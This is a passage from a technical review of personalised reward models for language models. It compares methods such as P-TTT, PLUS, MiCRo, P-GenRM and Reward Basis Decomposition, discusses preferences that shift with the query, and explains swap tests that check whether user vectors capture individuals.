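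P-TTT also came first on all three datasets with Llama-3.2-1B. Its results depend on both main parts of the design. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1% when Wang and colleagues replaced the preference loss with a text-prediction loss, and to 59.5% when they applied the updates at every token instead of only the last.

Meta Reward Modeling, the runner-up on two of the datasets, also stores a vector for each user, so the table does not show that vectors are a poor format. How a method uses preference labels may matter more than the format. In both Meta Reward Modeling and P-TTT, the label determines the direction of a gradient step, while a model that receives raw examples has to learn what the word "chosen" implies for a new answer.

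The comparison has limits. Wang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, using the original code and tuning guidelines. Both language models are very small, and all the users are simulated. In UF-P-2, the same two types of user appear in training and testing. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users, but the published accuracy combines their results with those of known users.

The results also conflict with what the earlier papers reported for their own methods on UF-P-2.

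| Study | Language model | Shared reward | VPL | PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | |
| Nam and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.1% | 58.4% | 69.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.9% | 50.2% | 51.8% |

Part of the difference for PLUS comes from the test pairs. Nam and colleagues' shared reward scored 58.1%, so their test set, like Kim and Kim's, probably includes pairs on which the two types of user agree. Such pairs raise every method's score.

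But easy pairs can't explain why PLUS gained 11.3 points over the shared reward in its original test and only 1.9 in the rerun. If both did equally well on the pairs where the types agree, the whole gain came from the contested pairs, and PLUS would have scored at least 61% on those, well above the 51.8% in the rerun.

A more likely explanation is that the summariser learned little in the rerun. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, an untrained summariser gained 1.8 points over the shared reward, almost the same gain Wang and colleagues found for PLUS. Nam and colleagues warn that joint training may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They used a 3-billion-parameter summariser and 10,000 training samples, while Wang and colleagues had about 7,500 samples and don't report the summariser's size.

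VPL's accuracy differs by about 25 points between its original test and the rerun by Wang and colleagues, even though in both the shared reward scored almost exactly 50% and the histories came from a pool of 100 pairs. Posterior collapse in the rerun could explain the gap, since the original runs had the penalty switched off, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether it occurred.

In each of the three studies, the researchers' own new method beat the earlier ones. P-TTT's 75.4% is almost the same as VPL's original 74.8%, although the language models differ. P-TTT therefore looks promising for simulated users, but the figures don't establish a ranking of the four forms. That would require independent researchers to tune all the methods equally well on the same real users.

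### Reading, correcting and storing what the system knows

The forms also differ in ways that accuracy does not measure.

| Form | Can the user read it? | How can the user correct it? | What does the system store? | What does scoring an answer require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | No | Make new choices or relabel old ones | One list of numbers | Little more than a shared reward model |
| Text profile | Yes | Edit the text | Under 100 words in PLUS | A slightly longer input |
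| Raw examples | Yes, but they are long | Delete or relabel past choices | Full prompts and answers | A much longer input |
| Adapted weights | No | Delete or relabel past choices, then update again | Changed parameters | Little more than a shared reward model, once adapted |

A text profile is the easiest to inspect, but it can still be wrong. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare personas with what PRISM participants had written about their wishes before they started. Personas from a 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time.

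Editing a profile helps only if the reward model responds as the user intended. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries, but did not test this. PLUS trains the summariser and the reward model together, so the reward model could learn to rely on phrases that mean little to a human reader. Penalising the summariser for moving too far from its original version limits this, but they found that a weaker penalty worked better on PRISM. A direct test would be to change "prefers short answers" to "prefers long answers" and check whether the reward model's ranking of a short and a long answer changes.

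With raw examples, a user can delete or relabel a choice, but Wang and colleagues' reversal test suggests that a small reward model's output may hardly change. The effect is more predictable in P-TTT, where each past pair adds its own term to the update. With a single adapted layer, the system could remove a pair's influence by subtracting that term.

Text is also the only form that moves easily between models. Ryan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could use prompts that the 3-billion-parameter Llama had produced. The numbers in a vector or a set of adapted weights have meaning only within a particular reward model.

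Adapted weights need not take up much storage. P-TTT changes whole matrices, but v is the same for every user, so a developer could store only the summed difference Σ(k⁺ − k⁻) for each adapted layer and rebuild the matrices when the user returns.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as using raw examples, because the model doesn't need the past pairs in its input when it scores a new answer. Putting them back barely changed its accuracy. P-TTT was 6 to 10 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning with three training steps per test case. PLUS needs a second language model to write a summary, but it can reuse that summary until the user's history changes.

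## How do a user's preferences shift with the query?

In the linear model, user u's reward for an answer y to a query x is w_u · φ(x, y). The features φ take the query into account, so an answer's brevity score can depend on the question. For example, sixty words is long for a question about the capital of Peru but short for one about a tenancy dispute. The weights w_u, however, stay the same for every query. *FaST* (2025), a method that learns from a short questionnaire, has this structure. Frozen reward models compute the feature scores from the query and the answer, and FaST fits only the user's weights. Fixed weights can easily represent a person who always likes short answers, but less easily one who likes them only sometimes.

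### When opposite preferences cancel out

Suppose brevity is the only feature, and the shorter answer in every pair scores 1 point higher on it. A user has a weight of +1 on factual questions and −1 on emotional ones. By the Bradley–Terry rule, this user picks the shorter answer 73% of the time on factual questions and 27% of the time on emotional ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the user picks the shorter answer half the time overall, and the best-fitting fixed weight is 0.

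The model then gives each answer a 50% chance on every question, although the true weights would predict 73% of the choices. Ten thousand more choices would not help, because the best fixed weight would still be 0, the same as for someone who doesn't care about length.

If there are three factual questions for every emotional one, the user picks the shorter answer about 62% of the time. The fitted weight is then about 0.47, so the model always predicts the shorter answer. It is right on 73% of the factual questions but only 27% of the emotional ones, which is worse than random guessing.

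One fix is to split the brevity feature in two. "Brevity on factual questions" equals the brevity score if the question is factual and 0 otherwise, and "brevity on emotional questions" works the same way. The user's fixed weights are then (1, −1), and the model can again predict 73% of the choices.

Another repair is to let the weights depend on the query, as w_u(x). Let c_j(x) measure how strongly query x belongs to type j, and let A_u,ij be user u's weight on feature i for queries of that type. The reward is

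r_u(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j A_u,ij · c_j(x) φ_i(x, y)

This is still a linear model with fixed weights, but its features are now the products c_j(x) φ_i(x, y). The two repairs are the same in this form. Whether a fixed vector can represent a shifting preference therefore depends on which features the model has.

Fitting separate weights for each query type requires more data per user. Six features and five query types require 30 weights, while people typically supply only 5 to 15 pairs. In the brevity example, a weight of 1 estimated from 20 choices about one type of question has a standard error of about 0.5. If the 20 choices are split equally across five types, the standard error for each type is about 1.1, larger than the weight itself.

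When everyone's preferences shift with the query in the same way, a reward model can learn the shift as part of a shared feature. For example, if everyone wants longer answers to emotional questions, the feature could measure how close an answer's length is to what people usually want for that type of question. The model needs extra weights for each user only if users' preferences shift in different ways.

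### Evidence from real annotators

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of what it calls contextual preference shifts. One annotator preferred a lasagne answer with numbered steps to a remark that the choice of recipe depends on taste, but preferred flowing advice on last-minute studying to a numbered list. The paper connects this with a psychological theory that people construct their preferences to suit the task at hand.

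Two choices are not enough to show that the annotator's preferences shifted. The rejected lasagne answer contained no recipe, so the annotator may have preferred the more useful answer both times. A stronger test would fit separate weights for each type of query and check whether they predict the same person's other choices better than a single set does. Yu and colleagues also appear to have swapped the names of their two datasets, because they list Reddit posts with summaries under PRISM.

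### Mapping the prompt to a preference

PAL, the ideal-point method of Chen and colleagues, has a variant B in which the ideal point depends on the prompt. Each of the K prototypes is now a function g_k, which takes the prompt and returns a point. The user's ideal point is a weighted average:

z_u(x) = w_u1 g_1(x) + … + w_uK g_K(x)

Variant B measures how well an answer matches this point by the angle between them, so the reward (with higher values better) is

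f(y) · z_u(x) = Σ_k w_uk [f(y) · g_k(x)]

The right-hand side is a linear model with fixed user weights and one feature per prototype. Variant B therefore learns from the whole population how to split the features, and each user still has only K weights. In the brevity example, one prototype might favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to emotional ones, while another always favours short answers. But the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a user who prefers long answers to factual questions and short answers to emotional ones would need another prototype. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that new users had to supply more comparisons as the number of prototypes grew.

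The simulated users each had an interest, such as art or maths, and answered "yes" to statements that expressed it and "no" to others. Their preferred answer therefore changed with the prompt. With enough data and as many prototypes as there were interests, accuracy approached 100%. However, all users with the same interest followed the same rule, so their preferences changed with the prompt in the same way.

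Chen and colleagues also tested both variants on real people's choices between generated images. Variant B scored 71.1%, while variant A, which has fixed ideal points, scored 69.3%. People disagreed on only about 6% of the training pairs that several of them had judged, so the gain probably reflects what most people want for a given prompt.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use several reward functions, called heads, and a small network called a router that decides how much each head counts for a prompt:

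P(A over B) = Σ_k f_k(x) · sigmoid(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

The router's weights f_k(x) are non-negative and sum to one. Because the formula averages probabilities instead of rewards, a head with very large rewards can't dominate the others.

The method first trains the heads and the router on ordinary choices, without user IDs. It then trains the router on about 50 examples per criterion, adding a description of the context, such as the criterion the user wants to apply. To get better weights for each example, it multiplies each head's current weight by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability that head gave to the chosen answer and τ is a constant, then rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If two heads start with weights of 0.5 each and give the chosen answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, their new weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The router learns to produce such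 weights from the prompt and context alone.

On RPR, a dataset with nine criteria, MiCRo averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward. MiCRo's largest gain was on scientific rigour, where it scored 81.2% and the single reward 33.3%, but it did worse on storytelling, with 75.3% against 83.8%. On HelpSteer2, which has five criteria, MiCRo averaged 78.3% and the single reward 76.3%.

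MiCRo has no user vector in these tests, so two people who name the same criterion get the same scores. It handles query-specific intent that someone has stated. Shen and colleagues leave inferring unstated intent to future work.

### Writing new criteria for each query

A judge model can infer the criteria for each query from the user's history. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. Its judge model, also called P-GenRM, receives the query, the candidate answers and a random selection of the user's past choices. It writes a persona for this scenario, then a list of weighted criteria, which serve the same purpose as w_u(x) but are expressed in words. It then scores each answer against these criteria.

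P-GenRM trains in three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model writes example evaluations, using users' past choices and stated preferences. P-GenRM learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter.
2. Reinforcement learning gives P-GenRM one point if the user's chosen answer gets the higher score, and up to half a point if its evaluation covers the user's stated preferences, as graded by another language model. The aim is for P-GenRM to infer these preferences when the user hasn't stated them.
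3. Reinforcement learning continues with a growing share of difficult pairs and without the reward for coverage.

The table shows results on real people's choices, all with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, without the user's history | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Stage 1 only | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Stages 1 and 2, coverage reward only | 69.1% | 60.9% |
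| Stages 1 and 2, correctness reward only | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| Stages 1 and 2, both rewards | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| All three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Shared reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |

P-GenRM beat the shared reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. The untrained judge scored 58.5% and 56.2% when given the user's past choices, so the history helped it somewhat. The other ablations remove only parts of the training, so they don't show how much of P-GenRM's lead comes from personalisation. Some of the lead may come from P-GenRM getting better at judging what people on these platforms generally like.

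To test the value of adapting to the query, Zhang and colleagues compared P-GenRM's instructions with SynthesizeMe, which writes one persona per user. With o3 as the judge and no further training, P-GenRM's instructions scored 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and 63.9% on PRISM, while SynthesizeMe scored 67.7% and 58.5%. The PRISM difference is substantial, but P-GenRM's instructions also differ from SynthesizeMe in other ways, such as asking for weighted criteria. A cleaner test would give the judge the persona and criteria it had written for a different query from the same user.

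P-GenRM can also use the histories of similar users. Zhang and colleagues convert its written analyses of users' preferences into embeddings and group them into 50 clusters. They then train the centre of each cluster, which they call a user prototype, to help separate chosen from rejected answers. For a new judgement, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and the most similar users in that cluster. It writes several evaluations from the user's own history and one from each similar user's, averages the scores in each group, and adds the two averages.

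Combining 16 evaluations from the user's own history with eight from neighbours raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Using 32 evaluations from the user's own history did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%, and the differences are well within the standard errors. Neighbours alone gave only 66.9% and 57.7%. Combining 16 evaluations from the user's own history with 16 from neighbours gave slightly lower accuracy than a single evaluation. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from judging the same answers repeatedly, and little from borrowing from neighbours.

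The evidence that P-GenRM generalises to new users with short histories is also thin. When tested on such users, it ranked answers from six language models, and its average rank correlation with a reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The published values are consistent with a single ranking of six items in each of three subject areas, where the correlation can only change in steps of 0.057. The two models are one step apart in every area, and Qwen3-235B is ahead in one of them.

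### Predicting what matters for this query

*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma and colleagues, contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists, for each question, about five aspects the asker wanted covered. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covers these aspects and one that deliberately avoids them. The benchmark counts the first as the user's choice.

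Human annotators rated how well the answers met the personal criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the subject area. The chosen answers also scored higher on helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. This difference in helpfulness helps explain why existing reward models scored well above chance without any information about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76%.

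When Gemini 3 Flash was given the true aspects along with the user's history, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. The same model had written the chosen answers from those aspects, so the result partly confirms that the construction worked. It also shows that the benchmark mostly tests query-specific intent, because a judge given the aspects has almost nothing left to infer.

In practice, a system has to infer the aspects. Ma and colleagues retrieved ten relevant past questions for each user, with their descriptions, as a raw profile. Adding this profile to the input made existing reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to training, since these models had been trained to score a prompt and an answer, but not to draw inferences from a user's history.

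They then trained a separate language model, the planner, on LaMP-QA's training questions. From the current question and the raw profile, it predicts which aspects the user will care about. The reward model receives these aspects instead of the profile. This consistently recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above what the reward model achieved with no profile.

The result suggests that a user's history is easier to use after a model has inferred what it implies for the current question. But the planner may also have learned what people usually want when they ask a certain question. Ma and colleagues compared no profile, a raw profile and the planner's predictions, but they did not test a planner that received only the question, which would have shown how much the user's history contributed.

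Fine-tuning reward models to use profiles gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained five methods on Chatbot Arena, using personas that a language model had written from each user's past questions, and tested them on the benchmark's three subject areas. Adding a profile improved 12 of the 15 results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 5 with the 3-billion-parameter version. On lifestyle questions, it lowered the smaller model's score with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward from 71.2% to 68.6%. Because each person contributes only one question, the benchmark can't show whether a person's preferences change from one question to the next.

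### Looking up the preferences that apply

A system can also store preferences separately and retrieve the relevant ones for each query. EXACT, a method by Yu and colleagues, does this with a fixed list of attributes, such as "Concise" and "Empathetic". For each pair of answers the user has compared in the past, it looks for a few attributes to add to the prompt that make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It adds them one at a time, always taking the attribute that helps most. Choosing up to k attributes from a list of K this way takes about K × k trials, far fewer than testing every combination.

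For a new query, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds only that prompt's attributes to the language model's input. It therefore never averages a user's preference for short answers on one topic with a preference for long ones on another.

However, a single past choice is unreliable. In the brevity example, the user picks the longer answer on 27% of factual questions, and inferring the user's preference from any of these choices would identify the wrong attribute. Predicting a new choice from one past choice on the same type of question would be right 0.73² + 0.27² of the time, or about 61%. That is better than the fixed vector's 50%, but below the 73% possible with the true weights. Using several similar prompts would reduce the noise, but could include prompts where a different preference applies.

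VARS, the system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, stores notes that consist of a condition and an action, such as showing each step when solving algebra problems. Notes that apply everywhere go straight into the prompt. For the others, a frozen language model scores how relevant each note m is to the query x, and VARS adds a personal bonus:

score(x, m) = relevance(x, m) + (β_L z_L + β_S z_S) · v_m

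Here v_m is the note's vector, z_L is the user's long-term vector, z_S is the vector for the current session, and β_L and β_S are fixed weights. The highest-scoring notes go into the prompt. The query affects only the relevance score, so a note's bonus is the same whatever the user has just asked.

VARS updates both user vectors based on the user's next message. Words such as "redo" count as negative feedback and words such as "thanks" as positive. If the feedback is better than usual for this user, the vectors move towards the notes that VARS just used; otherwise, they move away. The update is smaller if the notes probably weren't responsible, for example if a relevant note was in the prompt and the user still complained. The session vector fades from turn to turn and resets to zero at the start of each session.

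In 3,600 sessions with simulated users, VARS completed 55.2% of maths and coding tasks, compared with 52.0% for the same system without the user vectors. The share of sessions that ran out of turns fell from 44.3% to 26.4%. A system that wrote a summary after each session completed 54.4% of tasks, which is not significantly different from VARS. VARS users wrote about 7% less than users of that system.

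It is unclear how the vectors could have produced these gains. After 60 sessions, the long-term vector had an average length of only 0.0033. Unless β_L or the notes' vectors are very large, its bonus changes a note's score by a few thousandths, enough only to break near-ties. In a separate ablation with just 150 sessions per version, VARS completed 74.0% of tasks with both vectors, 72.7% with only the session vector, 71.3% with only the long-term vector and 70.0% with neither. The difference between using both vectors and using neither is six sessions.

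The long-term vectors also carry little information about which preferences users share. Across all pairs of users, vector similarity and preference overlap had a correlation of 0.04, which is not significant. This may be because VARS computes a note's vector from the message in which the user expressed the preference, not from the preference itself. If a user asks for Python and for short comments in the same message, the resulting notes have the same vector, which mostly reflects the message's topic.

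### When a summary absorbs the topics of past queries

A summary of past choices may record what the user asked about instead of what they liked. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, measured how strongly content can hide personal habits, using written explanations instead of preference choices. Four annotators read the same pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their decisions. A classifier then predicted the annotator from an embedding of a single explanation, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

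The classifier scored 41.9% when the embedding covered the sentence pair as well as the annotator's label and explanation. A classifier using simple style features, such as length and negation, scored 50.2%.

To reduce the influence of content, the researchers embedded the label and explanation as e and the sentence pair as q, both scaled to length 1, and computed

e − (e · q) q

This removes the part of e that points in the same direction as q. For example, if q is (1, 0) and e is (0.8, 0.6), the result is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. With these embeddings, the classifier scored 56.5%. Some of the improvement may come from e leaving out the text of the sentence pair, which the original embedding included, rather than from the subtraction.

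All four annotators judged the same sentences, so the content did not help identify who had written an explanation. Chatbot users choose their own topics, so content is a good indicator of who they are. Removing content from their embeddings could therefore make users harder to identify while summarising their preferences better. A reward model can also use content to identify users, and some small models may already do so by recognising a user's past questions.

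A simpler way to remove much of the topic is to subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common. P-TTT, the adapted-weights method, builds its updates from such differences, whereas VPL's encoder has to learn to filter out the topics.

Averaging also reduces the influence of content, because topics vary between items while personal habits recur. When the classifier received the average of 50 explanations by the same annotator, with the content direction removed from each, its accuracy rose to 96.4%. But averaging over all queries also cancels any preference that changes with the query, as it did with the weights of +1 and −1 in the brevity example. Averaging within each type of query would preserve these preferences, but each average would use fewer choices.

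## Do learned user vectors predict the individual or only the population?

A personalised reward model can beat an ordinary one without having learned anything about individuals. The ordinary model is often a base reward model trained on other people's choices between other answers, while the personalised model also trains on choices from the dataset used for the test. If the people in that dataset share a taste that the base model missed, such as a liking for confident answers, the personalised model can learn it and predict everyone's choices better, even if every user's vector is useless.

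### Two checks on the user's vector

The first check removes the user's vector, or replaces it with the average vector, and leaves the rest of the trained model unchanged. If accuracy stays the same, the model's gain comes from what users have in common. The second check, the swap test, gives the model another user's vector. If the vectors hold information about particular people, the predictions should get worse.

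Some invented accuracies show why researchers need both checks.

| Base reward model | Vector removed | Another user's vector | User's own vector | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 66% | The population |
| 60% | 66% | 62% | 66% | The population, although vectors differ between users |
| 60% | 63% | 61% | 66% | Half the population, half the individual |

The result in the second row can occur when the model fits each user's vector to very few choices. Each vector then contains some real information about its user and a lot of noise. If the information helps as much as the noise hurts, the user's own vector predicts their choices no better than using no vector. Another user's vector is also noisy but lacks the information about this user, so it predicts worse.

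*Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, calls the gain over the best non-personalised alternative the utility gap and the loss from a swap the identifiability gap. A positive identifiability gap does not imply a positive utility gap.

The audit has to swap users' vectors after training. If Ana and Ben have each other's vectors throughout training, the model learns Ana's preferences in the vector labelled as Ben's, and accuracy doesn't change. The audit also exchanges weights only between users with similar levels of activity, because activity affects what a system learns about a user independently of their preferences.

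The result also depends on who the other user is. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), a user's own history gave an accuracy 10.1 points higher than a random user's history and 4.8 points higher than no history, but only 3.6 points higher than a similar user's. More than half of the 10.1-point gap therefore came from the random user's history lowering accuracy, so swapping in a random user's history can exaggerate how much personalisation helps.

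A random swap can also understate an effect. If half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, about half of the swaps give a user the vector of someone with the same preference.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed a model whose user term is easy to remove. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) is a linear model with shared features, and it splits each user's weights into two parts:

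w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. The reward is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

where e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen base reward model computes for the answer, and the columns of the matrix V are the shared features. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together. The product Vw̄ is the population direction, and setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single shared reward model. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative.

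The formula alone doesn't determine the split, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all rewards unchanged. Two penalties settle it:

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users)

For any given set of user rewards, the total penalty is smallest when the population direction Vw̄ equals the average of the users' directions multiplied by λ_δ / (λ_pop + λ_δ). With the tuned values λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, this factor is 0.999, so the population direction is practically the average of the users' directions.

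Eldagla and colleagues' main test used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. The base reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and RBD scored 3.0 points higher. Removing every δ_u lowered RBD's accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole gain came from the population direction.

The user terms made no measurable difference at any of nine penalty strengths, including zero, which suggests that the penalty did not cause this result by keeping the deviations too small to matter. There was also no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of pairs per user does not seem to explain it either.

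In a separate test, they fitted RBD to 140 of the users, froze V and w̄, and then fitted only δ_u for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Base reward model | Population direction only | With the user's δ_u | Difference made by δ_u (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
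| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Five choices from a new user made predictions 1.2 points worse, although this loss is within the spread of the three runs. The choices never improved predictions. The first row also shows why comparing only with the base model is misleading. After five choices, the personalised model beats the base model by 1.6 points, but it would do better without any information about the user.

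Eldagla and colleagues also ran the swap test on Community Alignment and on 1,029 PRISM participants. On both datasets, a direction fitted to a user predicted that user's held-out choices no better than a direction fitted to another user chosen at random.

In these results, the "population" is the people in one dataset. The shared part of RBD describes what they tend to choose among that dataset's answers, which may not be what people prefer in general. When 941 Community Alignment users were split into two halves and a direction was fitted to each, the first half's direction scored 67.0% on the second half's held-out pairs, almost the same as the second half's own direction (67.2%). But a direction learned on PRISM did not transfer to Community Alignment. In one comparison, it scored 59.8% there, below the base reward model's 63.6%, while the direction learned on Community Alignment scored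 70.5%.

### What the planted preferences show

A result of zero could mean the users hardly differ, or that the method can't detect how they differ. Eldagla and colleagues tested the second possibility by planting preferences and checking whether RBD detected them.

Their first control has 60 artificial users, each of whom likes some of ten qualities and dislikes others. A language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, and all users chose between the same answers. If each user had received answers tailored to them, a shared model could have succeeded by recognising which answers were tailored to a user. The table shows accuracy on new prompts in one run.

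| Direction used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction for all users | 52.2% |
| Another user's direction | 57.7% |
| The user's own direction | 91.1% |
| The planted direction | 100% |

Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points.

The second control used PRISM's real answers. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in embedding space and removed any existing preference along it. They then split the users into two groups and shifted the embeddings of each chosen and rejected pair to give the groups opposite preferences along that direction. The shift was half the typical distance between two answers' embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even with only 15 pairs per user. It was 88% using each user's own direction and 57% using one direction for everyone.

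These controls show that RBD can find strong preferences of a kind it can represent, but they do not rule out weaker ones. If the difference between two embeddings were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would typically be about 1/64 of its length. The planted shift was half the length, or 32 times that component. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, but the planted signal was still very strong, and it was the weaker of the two strengths in the published results.

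Real preferences may also differ in form from those in the two controls, where each user's preference was by construction a fixed direction in the embedding space. RBD could miss a preference that changes with the query, or one about a quality that the frozen model's embeddings don't record. The second possibility is serious because all the experiments used a single base model, which had been trained to predict pooled preferences. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, reweighting the features of a shared reward model barely helped, but using features learned with rater IDs did help.

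An average over 200 users can also hide benefits for a few. If one user in 20 gained 4 points and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the result. Even in the artificial population, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction rather than another user's. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these data, and do not claim that individual preferences are absent.

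### A formatting error in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues used the public code for LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, as a baseline and found an error in how it prepares preference data. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list containing text, so rejected answers appeared inside square brackets and quotation marks in the language model's input.

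A model could then identify the rejected answer from its punctuation alone. The held-out pairs had the same punctuation difference, so testing on them did not expose the problem. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. Lee and colleagues got a similar figure in a separate run of LoRe on PRISM.

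The error also removed personalisation from the model. All of LoRe's basis rewards converged on the direction that detects the punctuation, so every user had the same reward. A swap test would have revealed this, because any user's weights would have scored about 98%.

They corrected a second error. LoRe can pull its basis rewards towards the direction that the base reward model uses for scoring, but the code had used a column from an internal layer instead.

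Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues as indicating that the formatting error affected the published accuracies. Readers can't check that correspondence, but the description of the error is specific enough to test against the code.

With both errors corrected, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base reward model on Community Alignment. It clearly overfit, predicting 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. Eldagla and colleagues switched off the pull towards the base reward model, which they describe as the most favourable setting for LoRe. But LoRe might have done better with a strong pull, which would presumably have brought its accuracy closer to the base model's.

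### Swapping users when choosing among 64 texts

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran a swap test on best-of-N sampling in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. A language model read a user's profile and wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that user, and a selection method picked one. They scored the chosen explanation with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely its wording matches a text the user wrote.

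Ma, Zhang and Zhao's selection method is a small ranking network with 2.8 million parameters. It predicts a candidate text's ROUGE-L score from three of the language model's internal vectors, which represent the request, the user's profile and the candidate. On Amazon products, its choices scored 0.048 higher than those of the best of four general reward models, each about 3,000 times its size. Little of this gain appears to depend on the user's information, because the score changed by at most 0.0008 when the ranker was given another user's information instead.

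The same was true of VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, whose user vectors were fitted or inferred from up to eight of each user's past interactions. These methods differed from one another by much more than 0.0008, so some chose texts better than others, but hardly any of the difference came from having the right user's vector.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao suggest that the language model had already personalised the candidates. It wrote all 64 with the user's profile in its input, so each suited the user to some extent, and the selection method only had to find the best written one. This is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the swap on candidates written without the profile. Alternatively, the vectors may have contained little about their users. The training labels also came from ROUGE-L scores rather than people's choices, so the test measures resemblance to a user's writing more than what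 the user would like to read.

### Swapping the examples given to a judge model

The clearest positive swap test with real people used raw examples instead of vectors. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 professional annotators to compare chatbot answers for harmlessness, helpfulness or both. For each task, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each, choosing either answer or "neutral". They later watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud.

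A judge model then received one to eight of an annotator's past judgements, in some versions with the explanations or a record of mouse movements and clicks. It predicted the annotator's verdicts on 60 other pairs. Three people had judged each pair, so He and colleagues could also compare an annotator's verdict with the model's prediction from another annotator's examples. The table shows averages over four language models and all versions of the examples. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score 33%.

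| Examples | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, other people's | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Across all numbers of examples, a person's own examples were better by 2.8 points on harmlessness (p = 0.019) and 4.4 points on helpfulness (p < 0.001). The advantage held for 15 of 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of 21 on helpfulness.

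He et al. say the advantage grows with the number of examples, as it should if the model is learning about the person. It does for harmlessness, but for helpfulness the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example and only 4.2 with eight. Part of the advantage may come from two annotators who rarely chose "neutral". For these two, the method skips the step that can predict "neutral", so it uses a fact about each of them that the examples don't supply.

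The practical benefit of using a person's own examples is smaller than the swap test suggests. Without examples, the judge model averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. A person's own examples raised these averages by 2.8 and 1.4 points. On helpfulness, the judge seems to have done worse with other people's examples than with none, which widened the gap in the swap test.

The judge model did not significantly beat a much simpler predictor on either task. The simpler predictor always gives the verdict that a particular annotator chooses most often. One likely reason is that the method balances its examples between "neutral" and definite choices. This helps the model learn when a person is neutral, but the balanced examples no longer show how often that person is neutral.

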